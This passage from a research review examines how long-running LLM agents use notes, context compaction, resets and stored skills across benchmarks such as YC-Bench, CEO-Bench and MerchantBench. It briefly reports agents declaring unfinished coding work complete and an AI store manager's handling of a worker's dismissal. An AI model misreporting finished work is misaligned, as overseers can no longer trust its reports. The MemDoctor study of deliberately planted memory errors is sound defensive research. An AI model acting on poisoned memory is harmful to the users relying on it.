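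Mem0 therefore appears to help in *EcoGym* and hurt in *AMA-Bench*, probably in large part because the comparisons differ. In *EcoGym*, Mem0 was added to a window that held only the latest 128 steps, so even an imperfect memory could add missing information. In *AMA-Bench*, it replaced a complete record that fitted in the window. Those records average only 57,000 tokens, whereas a full year of Vending-Bench 2 overflows even a million-token window. The plain-text approach also lost much of its accuracy beyond 32,000 tokens on a set of artificial records. Replacing an agent's history with notes helps least when the whole history still fits comfortably in the window.

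Zhao and colleagues checked how closely an agent's accuracy in answering questions about a finished run is related to its success in carrying out tasks. They tested one agent with six memory methods, having it play text adventures and write database queries. In the text adventures, it succeeded in 51.5% of tasks with their own system, 47.5% with the plain history and 30% with Mem0. Across the six methods, question accuracy and task success had a correlation of 0.96 in the adventures and 0.98 in the database work.

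In these tasks, better recall went with better action. But the tasks take only about 80 to 100 steps, while a Vending-Bench run has up to 2,000 messages. A run can also fail for reasons other than a lost fact, such as when an agent remembers the promised delivery date but still restocks too early.

### Taking away the history altogether

Some of the largest effects appear when agents have no memory at all. In Shopify's *SimGym*, simulated shoppers browse two versions of an online store to predict which will lead more people to add products to their carts. Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) tested it on 50 real shops. The simulated shoppers correctly predicted the direction of the change in 77% of shops when they could see what they had already done in the session. When they could see only the current page and a description of the shopper they were playing, they were right in 42%, which is no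 better than guessing. Of the agents that went off course without memory, 70.7% got stuck moving around the same pages.

This ablation shows one way missing history can cause loops, because an agent that can't see it has already tried a link has no reason to avoid trying it again. But Li and colleagues removed the whole session history, which most agents have anyway, and a shopping session is short. So we can't tell from this result what a notes tool adds for an agent that can already see its last few days.

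*Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026) reports a much longer ablation, using a small version of *Agentopia*, a simulation of everyday social life. Each run simulated five people in one apartment on a single graphics card, with a target of 52 weeks. The scaffold kept full logs of the latest five weeks, summaries of about 200 words for older weeks, and milestones of about 50 words for the oldest. Three runs with this memory lasted 52, 52 and 50 weeks, and the only full-length run without it also lasted 52.

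The run that stopped early had reached its context limit in week 51. Stored summaries take up room in a prompt, so memory can add to this problem, although Luo does not show that the summaries caused it here. There was only one run without memory, which is too few for a comparison. Completing 52 weeks is also a weak sign of coherence in a world where nobody has to earn a living. In the runs with memory, about 10% of activity records had a missing response. Among the solo activities in those runs with no missing response, 14% to 18% of the descriptions were exact repeats. Luo does not claim that memory changed how the agents behaved.

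### Notes that the agent can see but does not follow

In *YC-Bench*, an agent runs a simulated startup and has good reason to take notes. The startup begins with $200,000, eight employees and six possible clients. For about a third of the clients, the simulator at least triples the work after the agent accepts a job, so the agent almost always misses the deadline and incurs a penalty. In the main experiment the agent sees only the latest 20 turns, but the scaffold puts the agent's scratchpad into the prompt on every turn, so the agent has to decide what to write but doesn't have to remember to read it.

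He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each and call scratchpad use the strongest predictor of success. The three models that averaged more than $1 million wrote notes fairly often, at 5.6 per 100 turns for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.7 for GLM-5 and 10.6 for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Nano wrote almost no notes and lost money. In the most successful runs, the agents noticed that certain jobs grew after being accepted and wrote down which clients to avoid. The agents kept no list of clients to avoid in two thirds of all runs.

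This is a correlation between models, and He and colleagues did not run the same model without its scratchpad. A better model may both write more notes and make better decisions for other reasons. In a rough check calculated for this report from the published table, final money has a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the rate of note-writing and about 0.58 with the number of commands per turn. With 12 models, that difference is too small to separate the benefit of notes from the benefit of being more active.

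The agents could also find the traps with a command that lists past successes and failures for each client, however much history the scaffold has dropped. The scratchpad was therefore not the only source of the most valuable fact in the game, although it did show agents that fact without their having to request it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs show how little note-taking can achieve by itself. It wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns, more than GLM-5, but averaged $103,000 and went bankrupt in two of three runs. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether it could finish a job on time, and a rule to take one job at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. It also stopped updating its notes, which still listed $152,000 in funds when the real balance was $3,000 below zero.

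He and colleagues describe this as a gap between reasoning and execution. But the standing instructions tell every agent to run several tasks at once when possible, which contradicts Sonnet's own rule, so the agent may have been following the instructions instead of forgetting the rule. A builder who lets an agent write its own rules should check that they do not conflict with the prompt.

The instructions do not explain what happened to Grok 4.20. Its notes recorded that it had one month of money left. With six days of money left, it still accepted a job from a client whose jobs had always failed. Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model, also took a job from a client it had blacklisted. In these runs, the agent had written down the right fact and the scaffold had put it in the prompt, so neither a larger memory store nor better search would have helped.

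Newer models can also repeat a mistake after correcting it. The agents in *AutoVend* run 20 vending machines for 180 days and have a notebook that survives compaction. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several machines when the warehouse had only three left. The simulator rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it made the same impossible requests and corrected them the same way.

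In 13 of the 15 *AutoVend* runs, assets grew more slowly late in the run than early in it. But all five models had the notebook in every run, and stock and outside conditions changed over the 180 days, so the slowdown is not evidence that the notebook helped or hurt.

*Remember When It Matters* (2026) adds a second agent that records facts, tool results and unfinished goals while the main agent works. Before each action, the second agent decides whether the main agent needs a reminder. On a set of customer-service tasks, this worked better on average than showing the main agent the entire record at every step, and better than giving reminders without keeping a record. Reminders helped when they brought back something the main agent had seen earlier but was no longer using. These tasks are much shorter than running a shop for months, where reminders based on an outdated record could lead the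 agent to repeat the same error every day.

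## Clearing the context and restarting from a written file

An agent can save facts in notes, but the history in its context window keeps growing. When the history gets too long, the scaffold has to remove something. It can drop the oldest text, delete only old tool results, replace the history with a summary, or clear the window and restart the agent from a file. All four let a run continue past the window's limit, but they differ in what the agent can no longer see afterwards.

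### What each method removes

In the earlier drinks example, the agent placed the order on Monday, the wholesaler confirmed it on Tuesday, and the van is due on Friday afternoon. Suppose the history reaches its limit on Thursday night.

Trimming removes Monday's text first, then Tuesday's. The agent keeps an exact record of the last day or two, including any unfinished work, but no record of the order. It can recover some of the lost text by calling its tools again, which takes extra steps. Zeng, Huang and He (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 called tools more often than other models on *LOCA-bench*, a set of office tasks. They attribute this largely to trimming, which forced the two models to fetch the same information again.

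Deleting old tool results is more selective, because the scaffold keeps the agent's own messages and its requests to tools. The agent can still see the order it sent on Monday, but it loses the price and delivery day in the wholesaler's reply unless it repeated them in a message of its own. Anthropic's documentation page *Context editing* describes a version that deletes only results by default. A developer can choose to delete the requests too, which would also remove the order, because the agent sent it through a tool. The developer's program keeps the full history in either case.

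Compaction keeps something from every day, in the model's words. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has the model write a summary that preserves design decisions and unresolved bugs, then continues with that summary and the five most recently opened files. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that an overly short summary can drop details whose importance becomes clear only later. In the drinks example, the summary might keep "Friday" and lose "afternoon". *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that nobody can detect such an error from the compacted text alone, because the original is no longer there to compare.

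A reset removes everything except the standing instructions and a file. On Friday morning the agent starts with an empty history and reads the file. To complete the order, it needs the file to include the supplier, the quantities, the delivery time and the fact that someone still has to put the cans in the machine. The agent loses anything it knew but did not write down, though this also clears out any false conclusions it left out of the file.

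Timing also affects what an agent loses. According to *CTXAgent* (2026), Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode all compact by default when the history reaches a set number of tokens. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that this is often too late, because the agent has by then worked for many steps with outdated or mistaken text in its context. Compacting at fixed intervals can instead come too early, interrupting a half-finished subtask and erasing information the agent still needs. *MarkovSim* (2026), a scaffold for running computer simulations, avoids this by resetting at points set by the workflow.

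No method is best at every moment. *AgentSwing* (2026) describes a search in which DeepSeek-V3.2 was trying to identify a rapper. By turn 23, the history contained several wrong guesses and one new, correct clue. When the context was cleared, the agent went back to searching broadly. When it was given a summary of the history, it kept pursuing its main wrong guess. When it could see only the most recent turns, it followed the clue and found the answer. In another case, with a different model, clearing the context was the better choice.

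### Fewer agents give up, but many run out of turns

Web search offers the clearest measurements of these methods, because researchers can run the same question many times. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 100 turns per question and ran every experiment five times. It varied only how the scaffold handled the history, keeping the model and the turn limit fixed.

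Agents that kept their full history in context often stopped long before the context window was full. Some said they could not find the answer, and others gave a wrong answer while saying in their reasoning that they were unsure. The table shows the results for the open model GLM-4.7 on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| What the scaffold did | Correct | Gave up, or wrong and unsure | Wrong but confident | No answer | Tool calls per run |
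|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 33.8% | 58.2% | 8.0% | 0% | 28 |
| Kept tool results from the latest three turns | 42.0% | 39.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 50 |
| Deleted all but the last tool result at a set length | 46.0% | 33.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 46 |
| Summarised the history at a set length | 49.0% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 41.6% | 63 |

(The figures for confident wrong answers are the remainder after the other outcomes.)

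Every method raised accuracy, but summaries also changed how the agent failed. They cut the share of runs in which the agent gave up by 57 percentage points, while correct answers rose by 15 points and runs that ended without an answer rose by 42. Results for another model, Qwen3.5, followed the same pattern.

Counting only how often agents gave up is misleading because it makes summaries look like a near-complete solution. Treating every run without an answer as a breakdown is just as misleading. Most of these agents were probably still searching when they reached turn 100, so their runs are censored, and some might have succeeded with more time. The table doesn't show how many were making progress and how many were stuck.

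Xia and colleagues also tried telling agents to keep searching after they gave up, up to twice per run. The share of such failures barely changed, from 58.2% to 57.8%. Agents gave up more often when their history contained more failed attempts, even among histories of similar length. A reminder only adds a sentence to that history, whereas clearing it removes the failed attempts. The buildup of failed attempts may also partly explain why some agents in Vending-Bench did worse with larger context windows.

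The agents with shortened histories also did about twice as much work, which could explain some of their gains. Another way to use more computation is to run the plain agent several times, discard the runs that gave up or were unsure, and choose among the remaining answers. On question sets where agents gave up less often, this matched or beat shortening the history at the same number of tool calls. This method can work for search, but not for running a shop, where an agent can't repeat the same week and keep the best result.

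Other teams have reproduced the gain from clearing the context completely. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an agent that deleted all its earlier tool calls whenever its context window was 80% full scored 67.6% on BrowseComp. The same method added 10.6 points on the English questions and 9.6 on the Chinese ones in *QuarkMedSearch* (2026). *GLM-5* (2026) reports 75.9% when the agent keeps recent turns and clears everything if the history still exceeds 32,000 tokens, a higher score than from clearing everything alone.

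The gain from clearing the context shrinks on harder questions. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), clearing the context and checking the final answer together added 14 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on a new set of questions that need much longer searches. Accuracy on the new set was still only 16.8%.

These search agents restarted with little more than the original question, and most kept no notes. That works for search because the question contains everything the agent has to keep, and it can read the web pages again. A shop agent that restarted with only its instructions would forget its open orders and its promises to customers. The results from search agents are good evidence that clearing failed attempts helps, but they don't show how well an agent can restart from a file.

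### Anthropic's figures and an outside test

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced the memory tool and automatic deletion of old tool results in September 2025. On an internal set of search tasks, deletion alone improved performance by 29%, and deletion with the memory tool improved it by 39%. If both gains are relative to the same baseline score, adding the memory tool improved performance by about 8% over deletion alone (1.39/1.29). In a separate test of 100-turn web searches, deletion cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have failed when the context window filled up.

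The announcement contains no baseline scores, number of tasks or spread between runs, so readers can't tell how certain the gains are. The 100-turn test is also easy to pass, because the comparison was with an agent that had to stop when its context window was full, and any method that frees up space would let that agent continue.

Zeng and colleagues built their own versions of these features and tested them on models from other companies. Their agents do jobs such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails, and the researchers can make a job longer by adding courses and messages. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the tasks with about 8,000 tokens of material to read, but 15% with 256,000. The table shows the share of 75 tasks completed with 128,000 tokens of material.

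| | Plain agent | Old tool results deleted | Compaction | Memory tool | Programs that call tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.7% | 12.0% | 13.3% | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 44.0% | 49.3% |

One task is worth 1.3 percentage points, so each model completed just one or two more tasks with tool results deleted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the memory tool, Gemini completed seven more tasks, GPT-5.2 completed four more, and DeepSeek completed two fewer.

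These results show that a builder can't expect a 29% or 39% gain from adding similar features to a different model and task. They don't refute Anthropic's figures, because Zeng and colleagues did not test either feature on Claude or combine the two. For Gemini and GPT-5.2, deletion started only when the history reached 200,000 tokens, but the average plain run used about 101,000 and 141,000 tokens respectively, so in many runs the scaffold probably never deleted anything.

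With compaction, DeepSeek's average history grew from 191,000 tokens to almost 1.5 million, counting the text that compaction removed, but the model completed only two more tasks out of 75.

The last column shows a different approach, in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final result, so most of the raw text never enters the context window. This worked better than deletion or compaction for all three models. If long tool results are filling an agent's window, its builder may do better to shorten them before they enter it.

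### A simulated company with a weekly wipe

CEO-Bench uses resets over a much longer period of 500 simulated days. At the start of each simulated week, the scaffold clears the agent's action history and leaves only the system prompt and a memory file that the agent can edit, so a full run includes about 70 resets. Chen and colleagues chose this design because two open-source scaffolds, OpenCode and Pi, did not manage context reliably enough in early runs, but they give no figures for those runs.

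After each wipe, the agent can still use the programs and memos it saved in its working directory, and it can query a company database with 19 tables covering orders, subscriptions, cash and past settings. It therefore doesn't need to write down its bank balance or its customers. The memory file matters more for things the database doesn't contain, such as why the agent raised a price and what it plans to do if customers leave.

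Each company starts with $1 million, and each model had three runs. The table shows the six models with the most cash in their best run, the model that failed soonest, and a simple program without a language model.

| | Runs that went bankrupt | Average days survived | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | 462 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | 294 | $11.31 million |
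| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 378 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | 500 | $0.37 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | 500 | $0.08 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | 414 | $0.07 million |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | 36 | bankrupt |
| Rule-based program | not applicable | 500 | $15.76 million |

Only three of the 16 models finished any run with more money than they started with, and all three also went bankrupt at least once. The averages imply that Claude Fable 5's failed run ended around day 385 and Claude Opus 4.8's around day 134. Since the scaffold wiped the context every week in every run, the wipes alone can't explain why the same model succeeded in one run and failed in another. Differences in what the agent wrote in its file or random events in the market might explain it.

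The rule-based program beat every agent. It keeps prices and usage limits fixed, spends its advertising and development money on a few customer groups, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues found it by trying many settings and keeping the best, which an agent that runs the company only once can't do. Still, the program stores almost nothing about the company's past. An agent could have followed the same policy from a few lines in its memory file, so finding a good policy was probably harder than remembering one.

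Some agents also did poorly before they had much to forget. Every week, Chen and colleagues asked each agent to predict its cash four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 made much larger errors than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In the 50-day version of the test, no model finished above its starting cash. The context is cleared only about seven times in that version, so the losses did not depend on months of forgetting. However, it is hard to make a profit in a short run, because a new company spends money before its customers pay.

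A changing market also made the task harder. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulated competitor, which keeps raising customers' expectations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better with the same weekly clearing of its context.

Clearing the context also doesn't remove a bad plan that the agent has written down. Claude Opus 4.7's memos show that it settled early on spending less, waiting and protecting its cash. Claude Opus 4.8 explored widely at first but became passive once it had money in the bank. An agent that reads "wait and protect cash" every Monday may keep waiting, no matter how often the scaffold clears its history.

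Chen and colleagues did not run the same scaffold without the weekly wipe, so these results don't show whether the wipe helped. In the nearest comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse under Claude Code and Codex than under the minimal scaffold. Claude Code and Codex normally compact the context near a token limit instead of wiping it every week, but they also come with instructions written for software engineering, which Chen and colleagues suspect caused the drop. A fair test would keep the minimal scaffold, replace the weekly wipe with compaction, and check that the agent takes a similar number of turns per day.

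### A fresh prompt for every decision

A scaffold can go further and start with a fresh context at every decision. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for *Slay the Spire 2*, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a series of floors. Before each decision, the scaffold assembles a new prompt from fixed instructions, the legal actions, the relevant game rules, summaries of earlier games, and "skills", which are stored pieces of advice for situations like the current one. The prompt can include a short note on the strategy for the current game, but never the full record of previous moves.

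A typical game takes about 80 minutes and 67 calls to the main model. Fixed rules or a faster model handle about 500 smaller decisions. The part of the prompt that changes stays at around 5,000 tokens however long the game lasts.

Cheng and colleagues ran ten games on the easiest difficulty with each of five versions of the prompt, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the main model.

| Prompt | Games won | Average score |
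|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, nothing stored | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, nothing stored | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and skills written by people | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt and skills filled in from templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, skills written by people and summaries of earlier games | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

The difference between three wins and six has a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear in more than a third of such comparisons. The basic prompt also differs from the others in more than its lack of skills, so it is fairer to compare the full prompt with and without skills. That gap is only four wins against six, with a p-value of about 0.66. The skills may well help, but ten games per version are too few to tell.

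Summaries of earlier games, which Cheng and colleagues call episodic memory, added no wins. Their effect on the score is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 22 points worse to 15 points better. Skills and summaries from Gemini's games, used together, did not clearly help other models. They raised Qwen 3.6's average score but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's, and neither model won any of its five games with or without them.

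These experiments vary what goes into a fresh prompt. To compare fresh prompts with a growing history, Cheng and colleagues tested two publicly available agents, STS2MCP and CharTyr, which add each move to a transcript and resend the transcript to the model every time. Each agent lost all five of its games. In one game, STS2MCP's prompt reached about 500,000 tokens.

This comparison is not controlled, so it is not strong evidence against long transcripts. All the agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro for strategic decisions, but they differed in many other ways. Cheng and colleagues' agent set the model's thinking effort explicitly, sent easy decisions to a faster model and often carried out several moves after one call. The other two used default thinking settings, called the model for every action and played a slightly later version of the game. CharTyr often sent invalid commands and usually lost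 around the fifth or sixth floor, so interface errors probably hurt it more than a long history did.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the quality of their scaffold can't be the whole explanation, because even their basic version won three games. But the basic version shares most of that scaffold, so its wins only show that the stored skills don't explain the gap. The samples are also small. If all 20 games (ten with the basic version and five with each of the two other agents) had the same chance of success, three wins would all fall among the ten basic games about one time in ten. Cheng and colleagues agree that settling the question requires testing a version of their own agent with a growing transcript, and they leave that for later work.

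The difference in token use is clearer. For each point scored, the agents with growing transcripts processed 66 to 90 times as many new tokens, not counting text the provider could reuse from earlier calls. Part of that gap comes from calling the model for every action.

### Progress files for coding agents

Programmers can use a written file to continue a project over many sessions. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described two ways Claude Opus 4.5 failed when asked to build a complete web application, even with automatic compaction. Sometimes it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it sometimes saw in a new session that much of the work was finished and declared the whole job done.

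In Anthropic's solution, the agent uses its first session to set up the project, start a progress file and list everything the application must do. For a copy of the claude.ai website, this list had more than 200 features. Each feature comes with steps for testing it and is initially marked as failing. In every later session, the agent starts with an empty context window and uses the progress file and the saved versions of the code to learn what has happened so far. It then makes a limited amount of progress, updates the record and leaves the code in working order.

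The feature list makes it harder for an agent to finish too early, because the agent can see which features still fail. Working in small steps makes a session less likely to end halfway through a change. But the post describes what Anthropic's engineers saw and doesn't compare success rates with and without these files, so there is no way to tell how much the progress file, the feature list and the smaller steps each helped.

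The method also suits software development better than running a shop. Code stays as the last session left it, and the agent can run a test to see whether a feature works. In a shop, a delivery may arrive or a customer may cancel between sessions, so a new session has to check that the file is still accurate before acting on it.

Whether resets are worthwhile depends on the model, according to an update Anthropic published in March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this well enough, so the engineers used context resets, which took extra tokens and time. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this habit. The engineers then dropped resets, which Anthropic later called "dead weight" on that model, and relied on compaction to handle the growing history.

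With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineers also stopped making the agent build one feature at a time, and it still worked coherently for more than two hours on a browser-based music program. This kind of evidence rests on an engineer's judgement of a few builds lasting hours, so it can't show what would happen in a shop over several months.

Other builders can still use Anthropic's method of simplifying the scaffold. The engineers first cut back many parts at once, got worse results and couldn't tell which parts had mattered. They then removed one part at a time and looked at the effect on the finished application. A builder who added resets for an older model can likewise test a new model with compaction alone before using resets again.

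## Stored lessons and skills, and the errors they preserve

Besides progress files, which record where the work stands for the next session, an agent can store lessons about how to act. A lesson can keep influencing the agent long after the events it came from. In the drinks example, the lesson could be "check storage before restocking" or the false claim "this wholesaler does not deliver".

Lessons and the longer routines called skills go through the same steps. The agent infers a rule from what happened, and the scaffold stores it. Later, the scaffold puts the rule into the prompt or the agent looks it up, and the agent acts on it. The result becomes evidence for keeping, changing or dropping the rule.

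An error can enter at any of these points. The agent may infer too much from one event, or a search may bring up a rule that doesn't fit the situation. Less obviously, revision can fail because a false belief keeps the agent from seeing evidence against it. For example, an agent that believes its wholesaler does not deliver stops ordering there, so it never sees a delivery. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "memorization hallucinations" for when an agent assumes that its memory is accurate without checking it.

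### A year of running an online shop

MerchantBench compares a simple scaffold with one that writes its own skills. Shi and colleagues had agents run a simulated online shop for 365 days, choosing from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The shop holds no stock, so when a customer orders, the simulator uses the shop's cash to buy the product from the supplier. The shop gets the customer's money up to a week after delivery. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, can list up to 50 products, and gets a turn every 12 simulated hours. It mostly chooses and prices products, then replaces them as the seasons change or when they draw refunds and bad reviews.

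Each of eight models ran the shop three times under each of two scaffolds, ReAct and Hermes, for 48 runs in total. ReAct is a plain loop with the shop's 26 tools. Hermes, from Nous Research, adds planning, code execution, sub-agents, lasting memory and skills. The agent has standing instructions to save its approach as a skill after a complex task, to load any skill that is even partly relevant, and to correct a skill as soon as it proves wrong. Hermes also reviews the run in the background from time to time and writes or revises skills.

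The ReAct agents also had a simple memory, a document they could write to. When the history reached 160,000 tokens, the scaffold prompted them to save important information, then cut the history to the latest 30,000 tokens. The comparison is therefore between agents with a simple memory and agents with a richer one plus everything else that Hermes adds.

The table shows year-end assets in thousands of yuan. "Lowest activity" is the sustained window rate described earlier, which is the share of turns with any shop action in the agent's least active 30 days.

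| | Assets, ReAct | Assets, Hermes | Lowest activity, ReAct | Lowest activity, Hermes | Products listed, ReAct | Products listed, Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 | 99.4% | 66.1% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 45.0% | 31.7% | 24.0 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 39.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 29.4 | 52.2% | 19.4% | 49.9 | 49.9 |
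| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 42.3 | 53.3% | 62.8% | 26.0 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 16.7 | 30.6% | 33.3% | 23.5 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 24.7 | 40.6% | 62.2% | 19.3 | 48.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 10.6% | 17.8% | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| Average | 23.2 | 35.6 | 42.9% | 39.4% | 35.0 | 43.9 |

Hermes raised average final assets by 53.3%, and seven of the eight models earned more with it. If the two scaffolds were equally good, at least seven of eight models would earn more with Hermes only about 3.5% of the time, so some of the benefit is probably real. The size of the gain is less certain, because it falls to about 36% without Qwen3.7-Max, whose three Hermes runs differed widely.

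The agents were no steadier under Hermes than under ReAct. Their lowest activity averaged 42.9% under ReAct and 39.4% under Hermes. It was higher under Hermes for five models and lower for three. The drop in the average comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which acted in almost every turn under ReAct. Across the other seven models, the average went from 34.8% to 35.6%. These averages are calculated here from the published results for each model.

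A shop can earn more without a steadier agent partly because listed products keep selling when nobody is attending to them. In the simulator, a product's exposure to customers peaks 14 days after listing and then takes about another 88 days to fall by half, so an agent that fills its shelf and then does little can keep earning from those listings for months. Under Hermes, the average number of products on sale rose from 35 to 44. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gained the most listings, ended with 64% and 71% more money. Fuller shelves can't fully explain the gains, though, because Qwen3.7-Plus had a full shelf under both scaffolds and still ended with 42% more money under Hermes.

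Acting in every turn does not by itself earn much in this shop. A simple rule-based program did so and finished with about 24,500 yuan, close to the ReAct average. Three people with no experience of online selling also acted in every turn and averaged 217,600 yuan, more than three and a half times the best average for any agent.

Shi and colleagues did not test the parts of Hermes separately, but the differences between models rule out some simple explanations. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus never ran code, so code execution can't explain their gains. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote no skills and ended with 12% more money, while Kimi K2.6 wrote a skill in all three runs and ended with 4% less. Running Hermes with only its skill-writing switched off would be a much better test of whether writing skills helps.

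### What the shopkeepers wrote down

In 17 of the 24 Hermes runs, the agent finished with at least one skill created during the run. There were 18 of these skills, and the agents reused all but one. GPT-5.6 Sol's skill described a routine for each turn: gather evidence, deal with risks, calculate the profit per order, change the product range and check the result. The agent revised it 9, 15 and 7 times in its three runs.

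Frequent revision was not a sign of quality. Each DeepSeek model had a run with 20 revisions, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest average assets under Hermes. Shi and colleagues found that some skills cited evidence for each change, while others accumulated unsorted notes or duplicated one another.

Claude Opus 4.8 used the memory tool instead, 261 times over three runs. It dated its hypotheses about the shop and marked them as validated or rejected, but in one run it still wrongly inferred that removing weak products would concentrate traffic on the rest. In the simulator each listing has its own demand, and according to the model's standing instructions, empty slots reduce exposure. In that run the shop had 47 products on sale on Day 54 and three on Day 322.

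The memory may not have caused this mistake, since the same model also stocked few products under ReAct, 24 on average. But a stored rule let the mistake last for most of a year. Marking a hypothesis as validated adds little protection when the model that inferred it also does the marking.

In a Qwen3.7-Max run, the agent concluded on Day 282 that the business would end on Day 285, although its instructions gave the correct length of 365 days. It stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left. It dropped the belief once the simulation passed Day 285, because the business had clearly not ended on the expected date. The belief about traffic was harder to disprove. Rising sales of the remaining products would seem to confirm it, and if sales fell, the agent could blame the season.

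In one Hermes run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on Day 104 that its store could not recover, although it still had useful actions available. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 turns. Shi and colleagues do not trace this to a stored lesson. Whether it was a breakdown in the sense used here depends on whether the agent's actions in the other 168 turns were useful. All three cases are illustrations and don't show how many of the 24 Hermes runs contained a lasting false belief.

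### Does experience become a usable rule?

It is hard to tell whether an agent has learned anything when its whole scaffold changes. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a later test the same and varies what the agent experienced before it. The agents had no store of lessons, only earlier experience placed in the prompt, so the results are a baseline for evaluating memory systems.

In the first part, the agent asks up to 20 questions to uncover the hidden explanation of a strange story. Before the test story, it works through six others and keeps a record of each, with the official solution, a model dialogue, its own guess and its score. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 24.5 out of 100 without this experience and 37.1 with it, and the 95% interval for the gain was about 7 to 20 points. None of the other four models clearly improved, since their intervals included zero, and Kimi K2 Thinking's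 average fell.

The second part varies what a person teaches. The agent tries a computation, receives either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and working code, and then gets the same kind of problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems with the explanation and code, and 6% with the answer alone. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%, respectively. All seven models did better with the explanation and code, by 32 to 90 percentage points.

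A memory that records only what succeeded therefore leaves out most of what a later task needs, which is a reason to store procedures. But the procedures in this test were correct, and an agent running a shop has to write its own, which may contain errors.

In the third part, agents run a vending business for a simulated year. At each decision they see the current state of the business and at most eight summaries of recent steps. GLM 5.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 each reached the end of the year in all five runs, so a capable model can survive a year in this simulator without written lessons. Hy3 Preview made an average profit of $1,555, but the simulator stopped four of its five runs after 20 days without a successful order.

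The final balance also doesn't show how long one agent took to recover. Cheng, Xu and colleagues found that, in a version without incidents such as machine faults and phishing, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished $495 ahead even though its profit averaged −$10 over the year.

### A rule that the manager forgot

An agent can also write a sensible rule and then fail to use it. Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages a real shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs. As Stan reported in *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action.

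Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this request, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An employee confirmed the firing to Pirate Wires, whose article *the first human fired by ai* also mentions other behavioral problems.

Luna had already written down the policy on late arrivals, so more storage would not have helped. Nothing connected the worker's lateness to that policy until a person did. In the YC-Bench failures described earlier, by contrast, the agent ignored notes that were already in its prompt. Forgetting may not explain the whole delay, since the warnings show that Luna knew about the lateness and may have been lenient. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired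 the worker much sooner.

### How one stored error spreads

The shop runs show that false beliefs can last, but not how much damage a stored error does. To measure this, researchers plant errors on purpose. *MemDoctor* (2026) changed values in the memory of an agent that was keeping records of a long dialogue that included images, then asked it questions. The wrong values raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with a control edit. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the wrong values were still in memory, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record.

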